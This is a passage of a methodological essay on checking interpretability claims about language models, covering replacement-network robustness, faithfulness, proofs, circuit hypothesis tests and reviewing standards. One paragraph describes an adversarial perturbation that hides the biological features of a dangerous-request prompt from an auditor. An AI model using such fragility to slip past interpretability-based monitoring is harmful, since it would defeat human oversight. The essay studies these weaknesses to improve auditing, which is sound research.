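A small $\delta$ means that the replacement still imitates the component. An auditor who reads the active features also needs them to stay the same when a sentence changes trivially. Ladner and Althoff measure this by comparing the 20 most active features before and after the change using the Jaccard index. This is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, or $s/(40-s)$ if the lists share $s$ features. The table gives the value in each replacement network's worst layer.

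| model | replacement network | one synonym | synonyms for all earlier content words | full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
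| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

For GPT-2's autoencoder, 0.27 means that about 8 or 9 of the 20 features remain after one word is replaced with a synonym, and 0.05 means that about 2 remain after a full rewording. This autoencoder is the least stable of the nine, and the reductions of 73 and 95 percent that Ladner and Althoff highlight apply only to it. The values come from attacks, which can miss the worst case, so the true minimum could be lower.

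However, the attack searches the box around the reworded sentences' activations, and most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence. In one example, the prompt asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and the permitted change is to replace "someone" with "somebody". At the point the attack found, all four biological features had dropped out of the top eight, so an auditor looking for signs of a dangerous request would have missed this one. Ladner and Althoff don't give a sentence that produces this point. They also chose the most ambiguous words as targets, and they didn't attack an autoencoder with frozen random parts for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the instability is due to what the autoencoders learned.

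They then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder for layer 6 with an added penalty on the size of the region the verifier computes. This cut the certified error by about 90 percent. The average number of features active on an unaltered sentence also fell, from 74 to 14.

The gain from retraining depends on the size of the box. Retraining lowered the median certified error from 320 to 95 when every entry could move by 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 when entries could move by only 0.01. The retrained autoencoder is worse close to ordinary inputs and better further away, so the choice between it and the original depends on whether the auditor expects an adversary.

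Even after retraining, the verifier could guarantee that only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features stay in the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21 percent of the one-word changes. Their explanation is reasonable, since a synonym that changes the model's output should also change a faithful replacement's output. But it's unclear how much of the instability comes from GPT-2, because its prediction stayed the same for the other 79 percent, and a loose verifier would also lower the number of guaranteed features. It would help to count how many features stay in the top 20 across real paraphrases that leave the model's output unchanged.

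The guarantees also apply to only one layer at a time. A guarantee for the whole network would require every output of one block to fall inside the box for the next, and for the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 the box is about five times too small. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to attention in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. For a bounded set of perturbations, they certify whether the most attended positions stay the same, how much attention falls on given evidence and how widely the attention spreads.

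### The right output by a different route

Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement network mechanistically faithful to the extent that it responds to perturbations as the original does. They warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function, and so could fail on other inputs.

To measure faithfulness, they changed internal values in the original network and in the version that adds back the transcoder's errors, then compared the effects. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so most of the error came from differences in the direction of the effects rather than their size. The discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. An explanation that follows one feature's influence for a layer or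 two is therefore much more reliable than one that follows it through the whole network.

The design of the transcoder can hide steps in the original network's computation. This work uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature in one layer can write to all later layers. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The cross-layer version collapses such repeated activation into features in the first layer, so it doesn't show this interaction. If the original network does work this way, the cross-layer version misdescribes the steps it takes.

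The failure is more visible on unusual prompts, which may be the ones that matter in a safety investigation. When a user asked for malware in a request with scrambled capitals and spelling, the model refused. Nearly everything the researchers could trace on the scrambled words was transcoder error, and they could not find where the features behind the refusal came from.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can learn a wrong mechanism even when the right one is available to it. The component being explained returns the absolute value of each entry of its input, which two ReLU neurons per entry can do exactly. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5 percent of the training data. A transcoder trained on this data learned an extra feature that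 responds to the repeated input and outputs the memorised answer, although the component doesn't treat that input specially.

The penalty on active features favours memorisation because it is smaller for one memorised feature than for three general ones. Suppose the memorised feature's activation is the sum of the first three entries minus 2, or zero if that is negative, and the feature writes this number to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input, these entries sum to 3, so the feature writes 3 − 2 = 1 to each output, which is correct. If the first entry rises to 1.1, the component raises only the first output, but the feature raises all three to 1.1.

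This suggests fixing the problem by training the transcoder to match the component's derivatives as well as its outputs. In the toy model, doing so removed the memorised feature but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah presents these results as preliminary. He also points out that a transcoder can diverge only to a limited extent, because it has to match the network after every layer.

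### Taking the weights apart

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue for decomposing the network's own weights rather than replacing layers with transcoders. A transcoder is a different kind of function from the layer it replaces, so it is hard to trace its features back to particular weights or to predict what the transcoder or the layer will do on other data. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each the product of one column and one row. Only a few pieces should matter for any given input, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should not change the output.

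Requiring this "in any combination" is much stricter than an ordinary ablation test. Suppose two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Both have to count as important because removing only one changes the output, even though removing both does not. During training, an adversary therefore searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage.

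They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. The number of pieces in use barely changed when they allowed up to eight times as many, whereas transcoders kept using extra capacity for narrower features. This is encouraging because narrow features can be a form of the memorisation in Olah's example.

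The strict condition held only against a weak adversary. Removing random combinations of unimportant pieces raised the original model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. When the adversary had 20 optimisation steps to choose the combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 with 80 steps and 40 with 320, compared with 67 when all the decomposed weights were set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would not be desirable, but they therefore need another way to decide how much robustness is enough. Their adversary changes the weights rather than the text, so these tests don't directly measure what happens on unfamiliar inputs.

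### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the kind of accuracy proof that Wu and colleagues later used to compare explanations. A mechanistic explanation scores well if its proof is short and the accuracy it guarantees is close to the model's true accuracy. Proof length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check the proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see proof length as a measure of the explanation's simplicity, and the closeness of the guarantee as a measure of its accuracy.

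The test case was a transformer with one attention head and no MLP, which reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. They trained 151 such models and tried 102 kinds of proof on them.

| proof | average accuracy guaranteed | operations |
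|---|---|---|
| run all 16.8 million sequences | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| also assume the worst about all sufficiently small numbers | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the sequence 3, 17, 60, 25, it checks sequences that contain 60, end in 25 and fill the remaining places with one other number, such as 3, 3, 60, 25 or 17, 17, 60, 25. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original sequence. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

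The third proof uses more of the explanation, including the claim that attention depends mainly on a number's size. It is a further 16 times shorter but loses another 25 points, because the explanation isn't exact and the proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to the most harmful values possible.

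More knowledge can also improve a proof without making it longer. Suppose two terms are $y$ and $-y$, with $y$ between 0 and 10. Their sum is always zero, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. A prover who knows how the terms are related can cancel them before taking minimums. Without a step of this kind, the third proof guarantees only 34.9 percent with about the same amount of computation.

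The tightness of the bound also reflects how well the explanation fits a particular model. Some of the shorter proofs replace the head's query-key table with its single strongest pattern, which is typically about 620 times as strong as the next. These proofs tend to guarantee higher accuracy for models where this pattern dominates more. Wu and colleagues' proofs guaranteed nothing for about half of the group-operation networks they studied. They count this as a success for the method because it exposed networks that the explanation did not fit.

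The main obstacle is that worst-case errors multiply. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the query-key table separately, the actual error remained small, but the error bound they could prove was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. Random errors usually cancel, but there may be no short argument for why they do in a particular network.

These proofs also had to be written by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate them from a crosscoder, an autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest possible error after layer $\ell$, then

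$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\, \varepsilon_{\ell-1} + t_\ell$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input and $t_\ell$ is the new error it adds. With $K = 2$ and a new error of 0.01 in every layer, the bound after ten layers is already 10.2. For a small story-writing model, the method gives useful bounds within one MLP layer but none for the whole network.

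Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron at once, because the proof accounts for only the strongest. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies about 30 percent of the total input to a neuron. A penalty during training raised this share to 60 percent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. This should make proofs easier, though not yet for a full language model.

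Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case proofs with estimates of how errors typically combine. Such estimates might work for much larger networks but, unlike the proofs, would not cover inputs chosen to defeat the explanation.

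## What should a reviewer require before accepting the claim?

Most claims need far less than a proof that covers every input. The claim that a head's weights resemble a formula more than chance would allow needs a good null baseline but no proof. An average over inputs is not enough to support a claim of equivalence. The table lists five claims that researchers make about simplified models, from weakest to strongest.

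| claim | minimum evidence | finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture can do this. | explicit weights for the same architecture, including its softmax and normalisation, that work when someone runs them | a proof that no weights of that size can do it |
| The weights resemble this more than chance. | the score and all the null scores, from a baseline that keeps the embeddings and word frequencies and repeats any search over heads | null scores that are often as high |
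| The model reproduces most of the component's effect. | an effect explained well above 50 percent on new text, with the ablation named and a score for substitutes that lack the mechanism | a score below 50 percent, or equally good substitutes without the mechanism |
| The component works this way on these inputs. | interchange interventions for which the rival accounts predict different results, with a restricted alignment and a random network as a control | swaps that give the result a rival predicts |
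| The two are equivalent. | a proof or a check of every case, in a stated respect | one counterexample |

A later claim doesn't necessarily imply the earlier ones. Transformers with frozen random query and key weights retrieve information almost perfectly, so a rule can reproduce a head's effect without resembling its weights. A failed training run also doesn't refute the first claim, because suitable weights may exist even if training doesn't find them.

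The last column is there because Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid only if it is falsifiable. They also value precision, and an explanation is precise when it concentrates its predictions on few possible observations. "The head attends to the previous word" is more precise than "the head attends to some earlier word", which fits almost any observation. Weakening a claim to match the evidence makes it less precise, so a reviewer should check that the new wording still rules something out.

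The copy-suppression work is an example of how to word the third claim honestly. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the post announcing it, calls the description of head 10.7 the most comprehensive of any attention head in a real model, but also calls it imperfect, citing the score of 76.9 percent and the poorly understood query input.

### Stating what an explanation has to answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general way to state such claims. It treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that has to answer certain questions about the network. The authors of an explanation choose three things: a distribution $\mu$ over questions (queries), a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. A query might be which probabilities the network would produce if someone set a certain activation to 2. If $q(N)$ is the network's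 true answer and $S_e(q)$ is the answer given by explanation $e$, the explanation's risk is its average error:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Familiar scores are special cases of $L_\mu$. For example, $1 - L_\mu$ is the interchange intervention accuracy when the queries are equally likely interchange interventions and each answer counts as either right or wrong.

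The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail that call for different remedies. Estimation error means that the result would change with another seed, dataset or setting, or that it comes from many tests without correction for multiple comparisons. Misspecification means that even the best explanation in the class fits badly, so the class has to change. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. In the fourth case, which more data cannot fix, researchers measured something other than what they claim, as when they cite a probe's accuracy as evidence that a network computes sentiment.

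The choice of queries affects identifiability. In a small example, an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the network outputs 1 if either node is 1. If the only query is what the network outputs for each input, a circuit with just $A$, one with just $B$ and one with both all answer correctly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. If there are also queries that set one node to 0 or 1, only the circuit with both nodes answers every query correctly. For example, with $X = 0$ and $A$ set to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with just $B$ predicts 0.

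The wrong circuits still do well on average. If the five queries are equally likely and the two inputs are too, a one-node circuit is correct 80 percent of the time. A reviewer who saw only that figure might accept an explanation that leaves out half the mechanism.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks authors to report the following:

1. the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, with the queries, admissible explanations and error measure;
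2. the remaining error of the explanation they chose;
3. whether the evidence singles out that explanation, and if not, the whole set that fits;
4. how much the result varies with seeds, data, checkpoints, interventions and choices of analysis;
5. a comparison with null baselines;
6. the scope of the claim (descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic), its assumptions and the alternatives that remain open.

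Authors don't have to use the notation, but they should be able to name their three choices if asked. The third item is the hardest to satisfy. Méloux and colleagues found that even a tiny network can have thousands of explanations, and nobody can list them all for a language model, so a reviewer can reasonably ask which rival explanations the authors tested and which ones they know they didn't test.

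The other items require less compute than one might expect. Rotating a layer's activations at random, re-randomising one block or shuffling labels takes at most one extra pass through the network and no retraining. Twenty random draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05, though a search over many heads needs far more draws.

The paper argues that many recent improvements in interpretability methods, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its reply to the objection that interpretability needs better methods rather than more statistics. It also argues that realists and pragmatists both need its safeguards. A realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, and a pragmatist needs a baseline because a benchmark of practical usefulness can otherwise give an artefact a high score. These replies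 are convincing, but the framework only makes the choice of queries visible and can't stop anyone from choosing ones that favour a preferred explanation. A reviewer still has to judge whether the queries suit the claim.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already turned some of these demands into working tests. One of their three strict tests, the equivalence test, checks whether the circuit outscores the full network between 40% and 60% of the time. Another, the independence test, removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores on individual prompts are still related to the full network's. If they are, the circuit has missed something relevant to the task.

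Researchers use the minimality test to find unnecessary connections in a circuit. Since nobody knows in advance which ones are unnecessary, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of that path's connections and record how much the score changes. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times to measure how much the score changes when a useless connection is removed. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than that.

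They applied the tests to six circuits. Two belong to transformers compiled from known programs, so the right answer is certain.

| circuit | equivalence | independence | minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| compiled: share of "x" so far | pass | pass | pass |
| compiled: reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| induction | fail | pass | pass |
| completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
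| John and Mary | fail | fail | fail |
| picking a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits are a useful check that a correct circuit can pass the equivalence test. None of the four circuits that researchers found in trained models passed it. About half of the connections in the circuit for picking a later year could be removed without making it less faithful, as could about a fifth of those in the John and Mary circuit.

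Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and the circuit passes unless the data reject it. Suppose a circuit does worse than the network on 70 percent of prompts. With 20 prompts, that result is compatible with a true rate of 60 percent, so the circuit passes, but with 200 prompts it fails. Authors could pass by collecting less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. A reviewer should ask for a test that the circuit passes only if the data reject the hypothesis that the difference is large.

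The equivalence test also does not account for the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 0.001 lower on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes.

Two flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, the researchers drew 100 random circuits to test whether the candidate is more faithful than at least 90 percent of all such circuits. To pass at the usual significance level, it must beat at least 96 of the 100. The John and Mary circuit and the one for picking a later year both failed every strict test, but they were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 percent the size of the full model. A circuit can therefore be far better than chance without being close to equivalent to the network.

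A circuit passes the other flexible test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit. All four circuits passed when the random ones came from the rest of the network, and all but the one for Python documentation passed when the random ones came from the whole network. But for the John and Mary task and for picking a later year, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit when the replacement values came from altered prompts. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Damage from removal is therefore poor evidence for a circuit on its own, and a reviewer should ask to see it under more than one kind of ablation.

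### Thresholds fixed before the analysis

Every test above depends on a threshold, and authors who choose it after seeing the results can nearly always pass. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four thresholds in advance for an explanation of a two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets. The KL divergence between explanation and model had to be below 0.0001, and the mean squared difference in any weight matrix below 0.001. The predicted effects of patching, and those of ablating single components, each had to correlate with the measured effects above 0.99. McCann argues that if a claim misses such a threshold, it has failed in a specific way, and its author can't quietly replace it with a weaker claim.

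McCann reports the divergence of 0.000174 as a near miss. Without a fixed threshold, McCann could easily have called 0.0002 the standard and reported a success.

The other three results passed, but McCann says they mean little. The explanation is the trained model itself, with its normalisation folded into the weights and a role assigned to each part, so its weights match by construction. The correlations passed only after the method changed. The original plan predicted each effect from a gradient, which gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five training runs. The replacement adds up gradients along the path from the average activation to the actual one, and this sum is mathematically equal to the ablation effect it is supposed to predict. When McCann used the explanation to predict effects in the other training runs, the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69.

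A fixed threshold therefore gives no protection if the measurement can change. McCann reports only one deviation from the project's plan, a different choice of regularisation, but the predictor and the method for building the explanation had also changed. Reviewers should ask authors to fix the whole procedure in advance and list every departure from it.

Thresholds can also be arbitrary. McCann chose 0.0001 because doubling the test set revealed no new disagreements at that level, but that reason doesn't connect the number to the claim. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all half the true size would pass a threshold of 0.99.

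McCann's decoy, a copy of the trained model that merges neighbouring nesting depths in its output, suggests a better way to choose a threshold. Before running the main comparison, researchers can score a case they know to be right and several they know to be wrong, then set the threshold between those scores. On a common set of 100,000 samples, the decoy's divergence was 0.226 and the genuine model's was 0.000232. Any threshold between these values would separate the two, so it matters little that the genuine model missed the 0.0001 threshold.

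The paper also shows that matching features above a cosine similarity threshold doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will work on another model. McCann trained sparse autoencoders on separately trained copies of Pythia-70M. In the intermediate layers, at least 99 percent of one autoencoder's features had a counterpart in the other with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best match was above 0.9. Yet in most layers, an autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the other copy's activations worse than a constant would. Rotating the activations first raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

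McCann concludes that the copies differ by a random rotation, which explains the failed reconstruction but not the high cosines. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 features should have a cosine of only about 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and moved little during training. A reviewer should ask about this before interpreting the match.

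### A sample referee's report

Suppose a paper builds a query-key matrix by hand that makes verbs attend to their subjects. It compares the resulting token-by-token table with the tables of all 144 heads in a 12-layer language model. The best match is head 6.3, with a cosine of 0.8, and the paper concludes that this head "implements subject lookup". A referee might write:

> The construction is clear and the match may be real, but I recommend major revision because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36 percent of the table's squared length unexplained and no experiment tests what the head does. First, both tables contain the trained embeddings and head 6.3 is the best of 144, either of which could inflate the cosine. Please draw 200 sets of 144 random matrices with the trained heads' singular values, place them between the same embeddings, and report the best cosine in each set. If none exceeds 0.5,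 this concern is resolved, but if many reach 0.75, the match is almost no evidence about the head. Second, please report the cosine after subtracting row and column averages, and again for verbs attending to nouns only. If the second figure is much lower than the first, words such as "the" and "of" probably produce the match. Third, please replace the trained matrix with the constructed one, changing nothing else in the head, and report the effect explained on new text under mean and resample ablation. Please do the same for a rule that attends to the nearest noun. A score of 80 percent under both ablations would be convincing if the simpler rule reached only 50. Fourth, a table of token pairs gives each noun one score for "are", whatever its role in the sentence, so it can't represent that "keys" is the subject in "The keys to the cabinet are", where "cabinet" is the nearest noun. Please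 measure the head's attention on several hundred such sentences, including pairs that exchange the two nouns. The head should attend to the subject in both versions.

If the authors can answer only the first two requests, they could write that the constructed matrix resembles head 6.3's preferences among words more closely than random matrices with the same embeddings do. If they can also answer the third well, they could add that the constructed matrix preserves 80 percent of the head's effect on web text, relative to the ablations they used. To write "implements subject lookup", they would need to answer the fourth. If they can answer none of the requests, they can still present the construction as something an attention head could do and mention head 6.3 as a candidate for further study.

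Reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR raised similar points, in published reviews, about the paper by Wang and colleagues on the John and Mary circuit. An early version described the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", although the circuit explained only why "Mary" gets a higher logit than "John". A reviewer objected, and Wang and colleagues corrected the description. The same reviewer questioned the use of an average logit difference, as Miller and colleagues later did, but the published score is still an average. The conference's chairs also asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and for more cautious claims, and Wang and colleagues toned down several claims.

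### What exploratory work may leave out

Demands like these could keep useful work from being published. A researcher who notices a pattern may never report it for others to test if they must first retrain a model ten times and rule out every rival explanation. Wes Gurnee's observation about autoencoder errors relied on too weak a baseline, but it was still worth publishing because it led others to build a better one.

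*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this objection and exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. It also exempts studies of what people understand from an explanation, since these don't measure how faithful the explanation is to the network.

A paper presented as exploratory can reasonably leave out retrained networks, confidence intervals, fixed thresholds and a search for rival mechanisms. It should still report how many heads, layers and measures the authors looked at before choosing the ones they show, because nobody can reconstruct that later. It should also include one baseline that takes little compute, such as a randomised block, unless even that is impractical. The exploratory label has to apply to the title and abstract as well as the limitations section, so the title can't state that a head implements an algorithm.

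Strict tests can produce hypotheses too. McCann credits the fixed thresholds with the discovery of the rotation, because the failures across training runs were too clear to explain away. Researchers who lack the time or computing power for such tests can publish their code and recorded activations so others can run the missing baselines.
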